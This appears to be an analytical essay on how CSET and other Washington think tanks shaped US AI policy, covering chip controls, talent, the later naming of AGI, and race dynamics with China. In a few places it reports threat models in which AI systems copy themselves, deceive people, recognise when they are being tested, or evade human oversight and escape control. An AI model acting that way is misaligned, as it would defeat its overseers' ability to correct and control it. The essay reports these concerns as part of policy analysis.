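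The effect on the AI systems themselves is harder to see. In May 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released one of the best open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), reportedly trained on Nvidia chips it had stockpiled before the controls. CSET's 2025 annual report refers to policymakers' concern about a narrowing gap between American and Chinese AI, and to developers' growing use of distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Distillation lets a company benefit from compute that someone else paid for. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that controls on hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI.

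The controls may still have made a difference, since nobody knows how good Chinese AI would be if its developers could have bought every chip they wanted. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) credits the restrictions with a commanding American lead in some areas but doubts whether it will last. The rule on renting may provide better evidence. SemiAnalysis has already counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule came out, and data centres with Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut them off.

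## Talent, access to government and the later naming of AGI

Advisers who left AGI out of their briefings were supposed to earn officials' trust that they could use once the subject became urgent. It is fairly easy to check whether CSET's staff earned that trust, because their research is public and many of them later worked in government. It is harder to judge how they used it, because although several people from this network now talk openly about AGI, so do many people who never had a reason to avoid the subject.

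### Talent research

Talent was a good subject for CSET's data team because researchers can count students, degrees and company founders. In December 2019, three months after CSET's report on immigration policy, Remco Zwetsloot and three colleagues published *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States*. They found that in recent years more than 80% of foreign students with AI-related doctorates from American universities had stayed in the country. So the United States was already attracting these people, and the danger was that visa problems or better offers from abroad would lead them to leave.

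In October 2020, CSET researchers found that 33 of 50 companies on a *Forbes* list of promising American AI start-ups had at least one immigrant founder. In August 2021, Zwetsloot and others projected that by 2025 Chinese universities would award more than 77,000 doctorates a year in science and engineering, compared with about 40,000 in the United States.

Numbers like these are easy for a senator to repeat in a speech, but they are less useful for measuring strength in AI, because a magazine's list is not a representative sample of the industry and most of the 77,000 would not work on AI.

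The Biden administration adopted some measures similar to those CSET wanted. In January 2022 it added 22 fields of study to a programme that lets foreign science and engineering graduates work in the United States for up to three years. In his October 2023 executive order on AI, Biden told two departments to speed up visas for AI experts. Universities and technology companies had asked for such changes long before CSET existed, so it is unclear how much CSET influenced these decisions.

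Congress did less. In February 2022 the House passed a bill that would have exempted many foreigners with science doctorates from the annual limits on green cards, but the CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden signed in August, left the exemption out. CSET's work on talent may have won officials' trust, but the next administration did not have to follow it. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners.

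### Investment and definitions

In February 2023, CSET's Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong published a study of American investment in Chinese AI companies. They found that American investors took part in 401 deals between 2015 and 2021, about 17% of those in the data. These deals were worth $40.2 billion, or 37% of all the money the companies raised. That total included money from other countries' investors, so the American contribution was smaller, but the data did not show by how much.

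Six months later, Biden ordered the Treasury to restrict some American investment in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI. The rules took effect in January 2025. CSET had given officials a sense of the scale of the problem, but senators had already proposed screening such investments in 2021.

CSET also helped officials with vocabulary. In May 2023, when many of them were trying to understand ChatGPT, Toner published a short explainer on the terms "generative AI", "large language models" and "foundation models" and how they overlap. An agency that needed definitions for its own documents could copy them from the explainer.

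Toner told senators in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) that CSET had become "one of policymakers' most respected sources of analysis" on AI and national security. In CSET's *Letter from the Director* (early 2026), she called it the largest research organisation in the world working on AI policy, and credited its success to its team's data skills, foreign languages, security experience and technical knowledge. These are claims by the organisation's own leader. It is hard to show that other think tanks copied CSET's approach, though some have relied on its research. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank that grew out of the National Security Commission on AI, cited CSET's research on China in its *AGI Memo* (2025).

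### Where the staff went

Careers are better evidence of trust, because people in government had to choose to hire CSET's staff.

| Person | At CSET | In government | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Founding director, 2019–21 | White House, 2021–22 | President of RAND from July 2022 |
| Ben Buchanan | Member of the founding team | White House, 2021–25, latterly as special adviser on AI | Johns Hopkins University |
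| Tarun Chhabra | Senior fellow | National Security Council staff, 2021–25 | Anthropic, from 2025 |
| Saif Khan | Research fellow | National Security Council staff | Institute for Progress |
| Remco Zwetsloot | Research fellow | None | Co-founded the Horizon Institute, 2022 |
| Helen Toner | Founding team, director from 2025 | None | OpenAI's board, 2021–23, while at CSET |

Four of these six worked on the White House or National Security Council staff under Biden, which is remarkable for a think tank that opened in 2019. CSET's founders had built good relations with officials, although Matheny had already been a senior official and might have got his White House post without CSET. The access also depended on the party in power, and most of it ended when Biden left office.

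Zwetsloot's organisation, Horizon, later supplied people to CSET in turn. Kendrea Beers, who helped organise CSET's 2025 workshop on automated AI research, was a Horizon junior fellow at CSET. The press has criticised Horizon's placements in Congress, but placing fellows at a think tank is harder to object to, because a think tank has no public power.

### The first steps in 2023

CSET's China specialists had written about general AI since 2021. The first sign of a wider change came in July 2023, eight months after the release of ChatGPT, when CSET and Google DeepMind held a virtual roundtable on the risks of "frontier AI". The participants included Toner, three people from DeepMind, a researcher from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), and Chris Painter of ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities (PNNL, 2023).

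CSET listed the abilities that companies were testing for. One was autonomous replication, meaning that a model could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges. Companies were also checking whether a model could deceive people, plan far ahead, and understand its own development and testing. The list covers most of what people fear about loss of control. Arnold and Toner's 2021 brief on AI accidents had given a single sentence to the idea that a system might learn to resist control.

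The proposed remedies had changed too. CSET suggested that governments encourage, "or perhaps require", companies to test their systems and report dangerous abilities. Its summary of the full report, *Skating to Where the Puck is Going*, also recommended outside auditors and crisis plans for AI accidents. None of this necessarily represented the views of CSET or DeepMind as organisations.

Two months later, CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, testified to a Senate subcommittee with Jeff Alstott of RAND and Gregory Allen of CSIS. Murdick asked senators to consider "super intelligent AI systems" that could act in both the digital and physical worlds (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Advanced Technology*, 2023). He said such systems did not exist and nobody really knew how to build them, but he wanted researchers to watch for developments that would change the government's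 plans. He also hoped that people concerned about present harms and those concerned about existential risks would find common ground.

Alstott was more worried and less direct. Among the things that broadly capable AI might help to spread, he listed biological, cyber and nuclear weapons and "progressively more general intelligence". Most listeners would probably have missed the last item. His proposals were clearer:

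- Owners of computing clusters with over 10,000 advanced chips would report them to the government.
- Developers of the strongest models would protect them from theft.
- Independent assessors would check those models before, during and after training, and could hold back unsafe ones.
- Companies and the government would share safety problems without penalty.
- Sellers of synthetic DNA and the machines that make it would check their customers.
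- They would also screen long DNA sequences for dangerous ones.

By September 2023, at least two senators were ready for bolder ideas than CSET's director, Murdick, was offering. Mitt Romney said he was already more terrified of AI than hopeful, and after the opening statements he said the witnesses had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Maggie Hassan, who chaired the hearing, wanted all AI hardware eventually to be able to run only fundamentally safe systems, and Murdick told her he knew of no clear way to do this. ChatGPT and a year of public warnings had probably done more to prepare the senators for such ideas than anything CSET had written.

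### Loss of control in an executive order

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed the executive order that also dealt with visas. Buchanan was one of the White House officials who worked on it. The order's legal definition of a potentially dangerous model includes one capable of "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". This describes loss of control, but the order doesn't use the term "AGI" for it.

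The order also required companies to report very large computing clusters and officials to develop screening for synthetic DNA. Six weeks earlier, Alstott had asked the Senate for both measures. That December, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft the reporting requirements. Matheny, who was running RAND at the time, had previously worked at the White House.

This is the strongest evidence that people from this network used their access for the purpose its funders intended. They secured a requirement that the largest developers report their most powerful models and safety test results to the government, a kind of rule missing from CSET's early work. But Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A law would have been harder to undo, but they would have had to persuade Congress to pass one.

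### Plain statements, 2024 and 2025

Toner used the term AGI in her Senate testimony on 17 September 2024, describing it as AI roughly as smart as a human. She testified that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI were all explicitly trying to build it. People in policy treated AGI as "a science-fiction pipe dream or a marketing ploy", while many of the companies' scientists and engineers thought they could succeed within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. She considered this the largest gap between what people said inside the leading companies and what people said in policy circles.

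She told the senators that many chief executives and respected experts thought people might well be unable to control AI smarter than themselves. Some feared human extinction, and others feared that people would gradually surrender decisions to machines. She did not know how long there was to prepare or how hard control would be, but she called a "wait and see" approach "totally inadequate".

Her recommendations were more modest than her warning. She wanted developers to disclose their safety tests, licensed auditors to check them, and whistleblowers to have legal protection. She argued that these measures would also help with the harms of existing AI, so a senator who doubted AGI could still support them. She also wanted Congress to prepare stronger oversight that it could introduce quickly if AI advanced rapidly. That last recommendation makes much more sense to someone who has heard about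 AGI, which shows some of what officials may have missed in 2019.

The senators may have invited Toner more for what she had seen at OpenAI than for CSET's reputation. The subcommittee called the hearing "Insiders' Perspectives", and Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*, lists former employees of OpenAI and Google among the other witnesses. Toner had spent two and a half years on OpenAI's board, which she left after its failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. She told the senators that this experience had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". Five years of careful work at CSET surely also helped senators to take her seriously.

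By January 2025, SCSP had published a memo with AGI in its title. In March, six weeks after leaving the White House, Buchanan discussed AGI with the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein in an interview titled "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". Buchanan did not love the term, but he thought AI systems that fit it were likely within a few years, quite possibly during Trump's second term. Much of what he said concerned national security and the need for the United States to stay ahead. He had held the most important AI post of anyone from CSET, and he made this case publicly only after leaving it. Former officials often speak more freely, so the timing is weak evidence of a plan.

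RAND went further than CSET in naming AGI. It set up a Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, which helped commission the papers in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). RAND researchers also ran exercises about "the day after" AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) reported in *Infinite Potential* that participants' advice to the government depended on how much time they thought it had, which in turn depended on what they took AGI to be. Participants who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would require the government to bypass its usual procedures.

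Matheny led both CSET in 2019 and RAND in 2025. Under him, CSET wrote about chips, talent and China, while RAND had a programme named after AGI. RAND is much older and larger and has studied nuclear war since the 1940s, so it may have felt freer to discuss strange subjects. AI had also improved enormously in those six years.

### When AI Builds AI

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, January 2026) is CSET's fullest treatment of the subject. It reports on a closed workshop that CSET held in July 2025, where people from AI companies, government, universities and non-profits discussed what might happen if AI took over more of the work of improving AI.

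The main dangers participants saw were that researchers would understand and control less of what their companies were building, and that everyone else would have less time to respond. In the worst case, improvements would build on one another until AI was far more capable than people, while outsiders noticed little. Participants disagreed widely about how likely this was, but they broadly agreed that it was possible and that governments should start to prepare.

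Toner and colleagues described four ways that automation might go:

- **Explosion.** AI does a growing share of the research, each improvement speeds up the next, and people's part in the work falls towards zero.
- **Fizzle.** AI does more and more of the research, but the gains shrink and progress levels off early.
- **Bottleneck.** AI speeds up some tasks, but the remaining ones limit the pace. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the other 20% at their old speed, research would be at most five times faster (1 ÷ 0.2).
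- **Expanding pie.** As AI takes over old tasks, researchers keep finding new ones that only people can do.

It will be hard to tell in advance whether an explosion or a plateau is coming. People who expect an explosion can dismiss an AI system's failures as temporary problems with its tools, while those who expect a plateau can dismiss its successes as easy tasks that were always going to be automated first. Toner and colleagues therefore recommended collecting better evidence, such as how large a task companies hand over to AI and how far their internal models are ahead of the public ones.

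The paper discussed an "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence", and quoted a warning by leading researchers that people could irreversibly lose control of AI, with human extinction as a possible result. This language would have been startling in a CSET brief from 2021, but the main text avoided "AGI". Four of the paper's 14 authors worked at CSET in 2025, while others came from outside organisations such as Redwood Research and the AI Futures Project, where people regularly discuss these dangers.

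In her letter, Toner wrote that automated AI research was central to conversations among AI insiders but "largely absent from policy conversations". She had told the Senate much the same about AGI 16 months earlier. CSET was now using its standing with officials to introduce them to the subject. But most of its work still dealt with its original subjects. The security implications of frontier AI came last among the four priorities Toner set for 2026, after the American and Chinese technology industries, the use of AI in national security, and a project to map scientific research.

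### CNAS changes its vocabulary

The change could be uneven even within one think tank. In July 2025, CNAS republished a commentary complaining that talk of imminent AGI was distracting from the need for careful, evidence-based use of existing AI, and that AI laboratories were encouraging such talk (CNAS (2025)). By December, another CNAS commentary argued that uncertainty about AGI was no excuse for ignoring its risks, because a technology smarter than people might escape the systems they had designed to control it (CNAS).

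In late August 2026, CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official. Stokes examined how the United States or China might gain or lose power as AGI emerged. According to CNAS's newsletter *Sharper* (2026), this question had received less rigorous attention than the prospect of AGI itself.

Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, wrote a hostile account of the report for Futurism, a technology news site. Stokes had written that a country that was behind could try to sabotage its rival's AGI systems, and that such cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Wilkins presented this as a plan for the United States to bomb Chinese data centres. That may be unfair to Stokes, since strategists routinely describe options they don't recommend, but it shows how such work can sound to people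 outside Washington.

When Paul Scharre launched CNAS's AI initiative in 2017, he spoke of a new industrial revolution. In September 2026, he published *The AGI Moment*. CNAS opened an AI Policy Lab that November. Its publications also include *Sovereign Agents*, subtitled "The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control". Scharre's title and that subtitle would both have been out of place on CNAS's website in 2019.

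### The choice of words

The people and institutions in this sequence chose different words, and often took care to say whom they were speaking for.

| Date | Who | Main words for the subject | In whose name |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | CSET and DeepMind roundtable | "Frontier AI" | The participants |
| September 2023 | Murdick | "Super intelligent AI systems" | CSET's director |
| September 2024 | Toner | "AGI", "smarter-than-human AI" | Herself |
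| March 2025 | Buchanan | "AGI", reluctantly | Himself, after leaving office |
| January 2026 | Toner and colleagues | "Automated AI R&D", "intelligence explosion" | The 14 authors |
| August 2026 | Stokes | "AGI" | An author at CNAS |

Think tanks often leave opinions to their individual experts, so such disclaimers are normal. But the disclaimers also meant that CSET itself risked little credibility on AGI. Toner used the term most freely when she spoke for herself.

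In her testimony, she gave one reason for CSET's caution: policy conversations about AGI "often get derailed by definitional issues", because experts disagree about what would count as AGI. In RAND's exercises, people gave different advice depending on their definitions, which suggests that the problem is real. The term "frontier AI" avoids this problem, because the most capable models already exist and researchers can test them. Neutral terms also help sceptics to take part. Sayash Kapoor, who considers AI a normal technology, contributed to the 2025 workshop alongside people who expect superintelligence.

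However, the meaning of "frontier AI" changes as the frontier moves, so the term referred to much weaker systems in 2023 than it does in late 2026. It also leaves out what the companies are aiming for, so an official could read a whole report on frontier AI and think it was about better chatbots.

### Patience, habit or new evidence

Matheny, Buchanan and Chhabra began working at the White House in 2021, but the plain public statements about AGI came two to four years later. If the founders had been waiting to be trusted before speaking openly, one would expect them to have started sooner. They may have spoken privately, or judged that officials were not ready. They may also have had no plan to speak later.

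New evidence explains the timing better. The sequence began within a year of ChatGPT's release, and people with little connection to CSET changed their language too. Allen, who had worked on military AI at the Pentagon, told the 2023 hearing that AI had consisted of single-purpose systems until about 2020 or 2022, and that existing regulation did not fit the increasingly general systems that followed. He could have noticed this change in the technology without a long-held worry about AGI.

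But some of the evidence was available before ChatGPT. In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could already do many different tasks. Buchanan and other CSET researchers got access to it and in May 2021 published a careful study of how propagandists might use it to write disinformation. That was a useful subject, but someone who expected AGI might also have asked what a model ten times larger would do. CSET's staff asked their usual kind of question about a new kind of AI, which looks like habit or sincere doubt about AGI.

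Habit probably also explains why the change was so slow after 2023. CSET held a workshop on how superintelligent systems might arise 22 months after Murdick's testimony about them, although its China specialists had kept writing about AGI in the meantime. Toner's own habits varied with the audience. In *Helen Toner on the AI risk "you could not really talk about"* (2025), an edited interview from the month she became known as CSET's new leader, Axios asked her how the biggest AI risk had changed. She named people's relationships with AI companions, a subject she said people once could not raise "in polite company", and did not mention AGI. In her 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, she used nearly the same phrase to describe how people treated AGI around 2015 and 2016.

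Most likely, better AI prompted the change, and habit and professional caution slowed it. A few people may also have been waiting for the right moment. Toner is the best candidate, because she had taken AGI seriously since before CSET existed, but her time on OpenAI's board gave her new reasons to speak and a new audience.

Private records could settle more of this than published reports can. If CSET's slides for officials in 2019 and 2020 mention AGI, its staff were less discreet than their publications suggest. If staff discussed in internal emails when to raise the subject, they were more likely waiting for the right time. If they never discussed it, they more likely avoided the term out of habit or because they didn't believe in AGI. Georgetown is a private university and need not release its files, but agencies may have kept copies of the briefings they received. The public can start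 requesting records from Biden's White House, including those of Matheny, Buchanan and Chhabra, in January 2030.

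## Whether the focus on China fed an AI race

People in this network kept quiet about AGI partly because they feared that officials would race to build it if they heard about it. But they often wrote about competition with China instead. Officials could have concluded from this that AI was a contest, without learning why winning it might be dangerous.

### The critique of race rhetoric

Two Cambridge researchers had warned about such language more than a year before CSET opened. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) wrote that both an actual race to develop AI and talk of one might encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They accepted that the talk had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But they looked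 for other ways to describe AI's development that might encourage collaboration.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh worked at both Cambridge centres and shared the funders' interest in AGI. In November 2017 he co-wrote *Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl et al., 2017), a workshop summary on how to prevent a winner-takes-all race for AGI. So at least one person in these circles thought it possible to discuss such a race openly without encouraging it.

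He later became more critical. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he wrote that the US-China race for dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". He and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* that the real race for AGI is between American companies, which use the threat of China to lobby against regulation.

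### From a report to a careless race

The early think tanks did harm in this way only if several things are true:

- Their reports made officials see AI as a contest with China, or see it that way sooner or more strongly.
- Officials acted on this by spending more, regulating less or restricting China.
- The contest grew to include AGI.
- Developers then took less care, or China began to race in response.

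The last step has fairly strong theoretical support. *Racing to the precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can improve its chances by skimping on safety. More enmity between teams can make disaster more likely in this model.

An example with invented numbers shows why. A country can build AGI carefully, with a 40% chance of finishing first and a 5% chance of disaster if it does. Or it can hurry, which raises these figures to 70% and 20%. If its rival finishes first, the chance of disaster is 10%. The country values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and the rival's safe success at *v*:

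Careful: 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.90 × *v* = 0.38 + 0.54*v*

Hurried: 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.90 × *v* = 0.56 + 0.27*v*

Being careful is better if *v* is more than two thirds. A government that could live with its rival's success will take its time, while one that dreads it will hurry, which raises the total chance of disaster from 8% to 17%. The two cases involve the same technology and differ only in the government's opinion of its rival, which race rhetoric could change.

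Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger increases as teams learn more about each other. This suggests that CSET, which specialised in finding out about Chinese AI, may have added to the danger. But without good information officials may assume the worst, and some of CSET's findings, such as China's dependence on foreign chipmaking machines, should have reassured them.

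*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence presents a "trust dilemma", in which each country would rather hold back, provided it believes the other will too. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. If the paper is right, beliefs about a rival matter even more, because a false report that China is racing could start a real race.

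There is also good evidence that American officials use the race to justify taking less care. Lawfare quotes Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordering the armed forces to adopt AI quickly because "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He used the AI safety community's own term, "alignment", for the risk he was accepting. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for their website.

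It is much harder to show that think tanks gave officials the idea of a race. The fullest attempt is Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), which draws on a paper its writer wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. It names CSET and RAND among the organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking, and cites a *WIRED* report that traced the chip controls partly to Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan. Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the role of that funder's other grantees. But most of the people the article describes promoting the race ran or invested in companies. Paul Triolo's essay in The Cairo Review, *A Costly Illusion of Control*, gives ideas from this network a larger role. It traces the controls largely to two sources, one of them "compute governance", the idea that governments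 can influence AI by controlling access to computing power.

These accounts suggest that people from CSET affected what officials did about China. They don't show that officials would have been unconcerned about Chinese AI without them.

### Toner's reply

Toner thinks critics who worried about an AI race misunderstood where the rivalry came from. She told ChinaTalk that when she started out, around 2017, people in AI would ask why anyone talked about a race with China, then give reasons specific to AI why there wasn't one. But the US national security establishment was reorganising itself around competition with China in general. To its officials, AI was "only one small manifestation of that competition", and the AI community's objections were "irrelevant noise". Schneider, her interviewer, remembered people asking whether merely mentioning the subject would accelerate the race, a worry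 he dismissed.

American strategy documents from the time support her. The National Security Strategy of December 2017 described China and Russia as challengers to American power. The National Defense Strategy, published a month later, made competition between states a higher priority than terrorism. It listed AI alongside other technologies such as robotics, directed energy, hypersonic weapons and biotechnology.

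The armed forces were also interested in AI without prompting from a new think tank. CNAS's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018) describes AI as crucial to the Pentagon's existing plan for keeping its technological lead. Project Maven had already started using algorithms in the fight against Islamic State, and the Pentagon was planning a joint AI centre. That July, CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine rather than to any one weapon.

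Toner's reply is a good answer to the charge that CSET created the rivalry, but it is less convincing against the narrower charge that analysts helped AI become a larger part of it. In 2018 AI was one item in a list. By January 2025, Axios reporters were writing that Biden's senior officials had calculated every move on AI to keep China from getting ahead. CSET's founders had set out to make officials pay more attention to AI and national security, so it would be odd to assume that they had no effect. CSET encouraged officials to see AI as a security matter, and *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) found that people who use the “AI Cold War” framing mostly do so because they see AI that way.

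Toner also agrees with some of the critics' claims about the results. She told ChinaTalk that the American AI industry now uses competition with China to justify everything from faster permits for data centres to avoiding regulation.

In her 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, she distinguished competing from racing. A race has a finish line, and coming second is worthless. AI might be a race in this sense if the first country to build a self-improving system stayed ahead permanently, but she thought this far from clear and considered it risky to assume a winner-takes-all race. CSET's early reports on talent and chips were about competition in her sense, though an official reading them in a hurry might have missed the distinction.

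### How China reacted

Toner also doubts that the policies CSET recommended convinced China it was in a race. Chinese leaders had expected since at least 2015 to be cut off, so she thinks the controls on chipmaking equipment probably had little additional effect on relations. She is less sure about the controls on the chips themselves, which China clearly disliked. But she thinks relations were already bad, and that people who follow AI and not the wider relationship mistake those controls for "a bolt from the blue".

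Toner has an interest in this conclusion because it defends her own organisation's advice. But the order of events supports her on equipment, because the rules came four years after American action against ZTE showed Chinese companies that they could suddenly lose their suppliers.

Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a more dangerous "snowball effect" in which each American restriction leads China to look for leverage, possibly even over Taiwan. A mild response in 2022 is compatible with this, because each new control may matter little by itself and still add to a sequence that neither government knows how to stop.

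The controls may also have damaged cooperation on AI safety more than they damaged relations in general. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke noted that American experts blamed the controls for making joint work on AI governance harder, and that the United States had put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its export blacklist. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that the new American AI Action Plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", had made life harder for people in China who wanted safeguards.

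Toner gave other reasons for the lack of cooperation, none of which resulted from a think tank's choice of words. American diplomats remember a 2015 agreement in which China promised to stop stealing companies' trade secrets, and most believe the theft resumed within months. When the two governments discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent specialists in dealing with Americans. In her view, the governments did not agree on what superintelligence was, let alone whether it was a problem.

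China does not seem to have joined a race for AGI so far. Transformer points out that China's main AI plan, AI+, does not mention AGI, and that the government has not pooled the country's computing power in a single project. The five-year plan it released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". CSET's Hannas and Chang think this picture is too simple, and have argued that China is pursuing both AGI and practical applications. Toner sees little evidence that China's leaders are as committed to AGI as the leading American companies are. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also doubt that China is racing but warn that American talk could provoke it into starting.

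### The order of events

| Date | Event | Object of the contest |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | China announces that it wants to lead the world in AI by 2030 | AI |
| 2017 | OpenAI's Sam Altman tells US intelligence officials that China has an "AGI Manhattan Project" | AGI |
| December 2017 to January 2018 | New US strategies focus on competition with China and Russia | National power, including AI |
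| February 2019 | The White House and the Pentagon publish plans for AI, and CSET opens | AI |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts chip and equipment sales to China | Chips, supercomputers and AI |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | None stated |
| November 2024 | A congressional commission recommends a national project to build AGI | AGI |
| July 2025 | The Trump administration publishes an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title | AI, largely through the spread of American technology |

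By the time CSET opened, American officials had been talking about a contest in AI for more than a year. China's 2017 plan probably did more to start this talk than any think tank. Companies were also quick to invoke the contest. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that privacy rules on technologies such as facial recognition could leave American companies behind their Chinese competitors. That year, the investor Ian Hogarth predicted in *AI Nationalism* that progress in machine learning would itself create instability between countries.

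Official interest in a race for AGI came later. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT's release, senior members of the Biden administration became increasingly concerned about AGI and encountered the ideas that it was close, might arrive suddenly and would give whoever built it first a lasting advantage. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read essay that "the free world's very survival" was at stake.

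That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a comparable Chinese project. Toner had testified to the commission in 2019, but its job is to look for threats from China, so it would probably have seen AGI as one whatever CSET had written.

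Even then, the government did not settle on racing for AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser under Trump, called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction". The administration also let China buy better chips, which would make little sense if it were racing to superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, lists a growing number of Americans who advocate such a race but denies that one had begun.

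### Whether silence delayed a race for AGI

The companies' race for AGI did not depend on what anyone told officials. DeepMind and OpenAI were trying to build AGI before CSET existed, and ChatGPT's success attracted far more money and competitors.

The think tanks' silence about AGI may have had more effect on the government. In 2017, Altman told intelligence officials about a Chinese AGI project and said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the story "was just being used as a sales pitch". If Matheny, a former head of IARPA with nothing to sell, had started telling officials in 2019 that AGI was possible and would be decisive, some might have believed him. This is the best evidence that silence delayed anything, but it rests on one official's reaction, and most scientists advising the government at the time would have told officials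 not to worry about AGI.

Once people in this network began discussing AGI, they did help to connect it with beating rivals. In 2024 Dario Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", in which democracies would develop AI quickly while denying their rivals the best chips. He credited the idea to a draft from RAND, which Matheny then led and Open Philanthropy supported with large grants. But RAND's 2025 collection on the AGI race also included proposals for cooperation. One, which analysts could hardly have made without mentioning AGI, was for an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

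These events support the fear that led think tanks to avoid talking about AGI, because many American officials heard about it as a reason to beat China. They also support the critics, who can argue that years of reports on Chinese AI had prepared officials to hear it that way. The British government, by comparison, had heard about AGI from researchers who discussed the danger openly, and in November 2023 it held an AI safety summit and invited China. The comparison is only partial because British officials, with little chance of winning a race for AGI, gave up less by cooperating.

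If silence did delay an official race, it probably did so for about four years, from 2019 until ChatGPT made AGI hard to ignore. The best use of that time would have been to work out an agreement with China before either government badly wanted AGI. The two governments did not hold their first official talks on AI until 2024.
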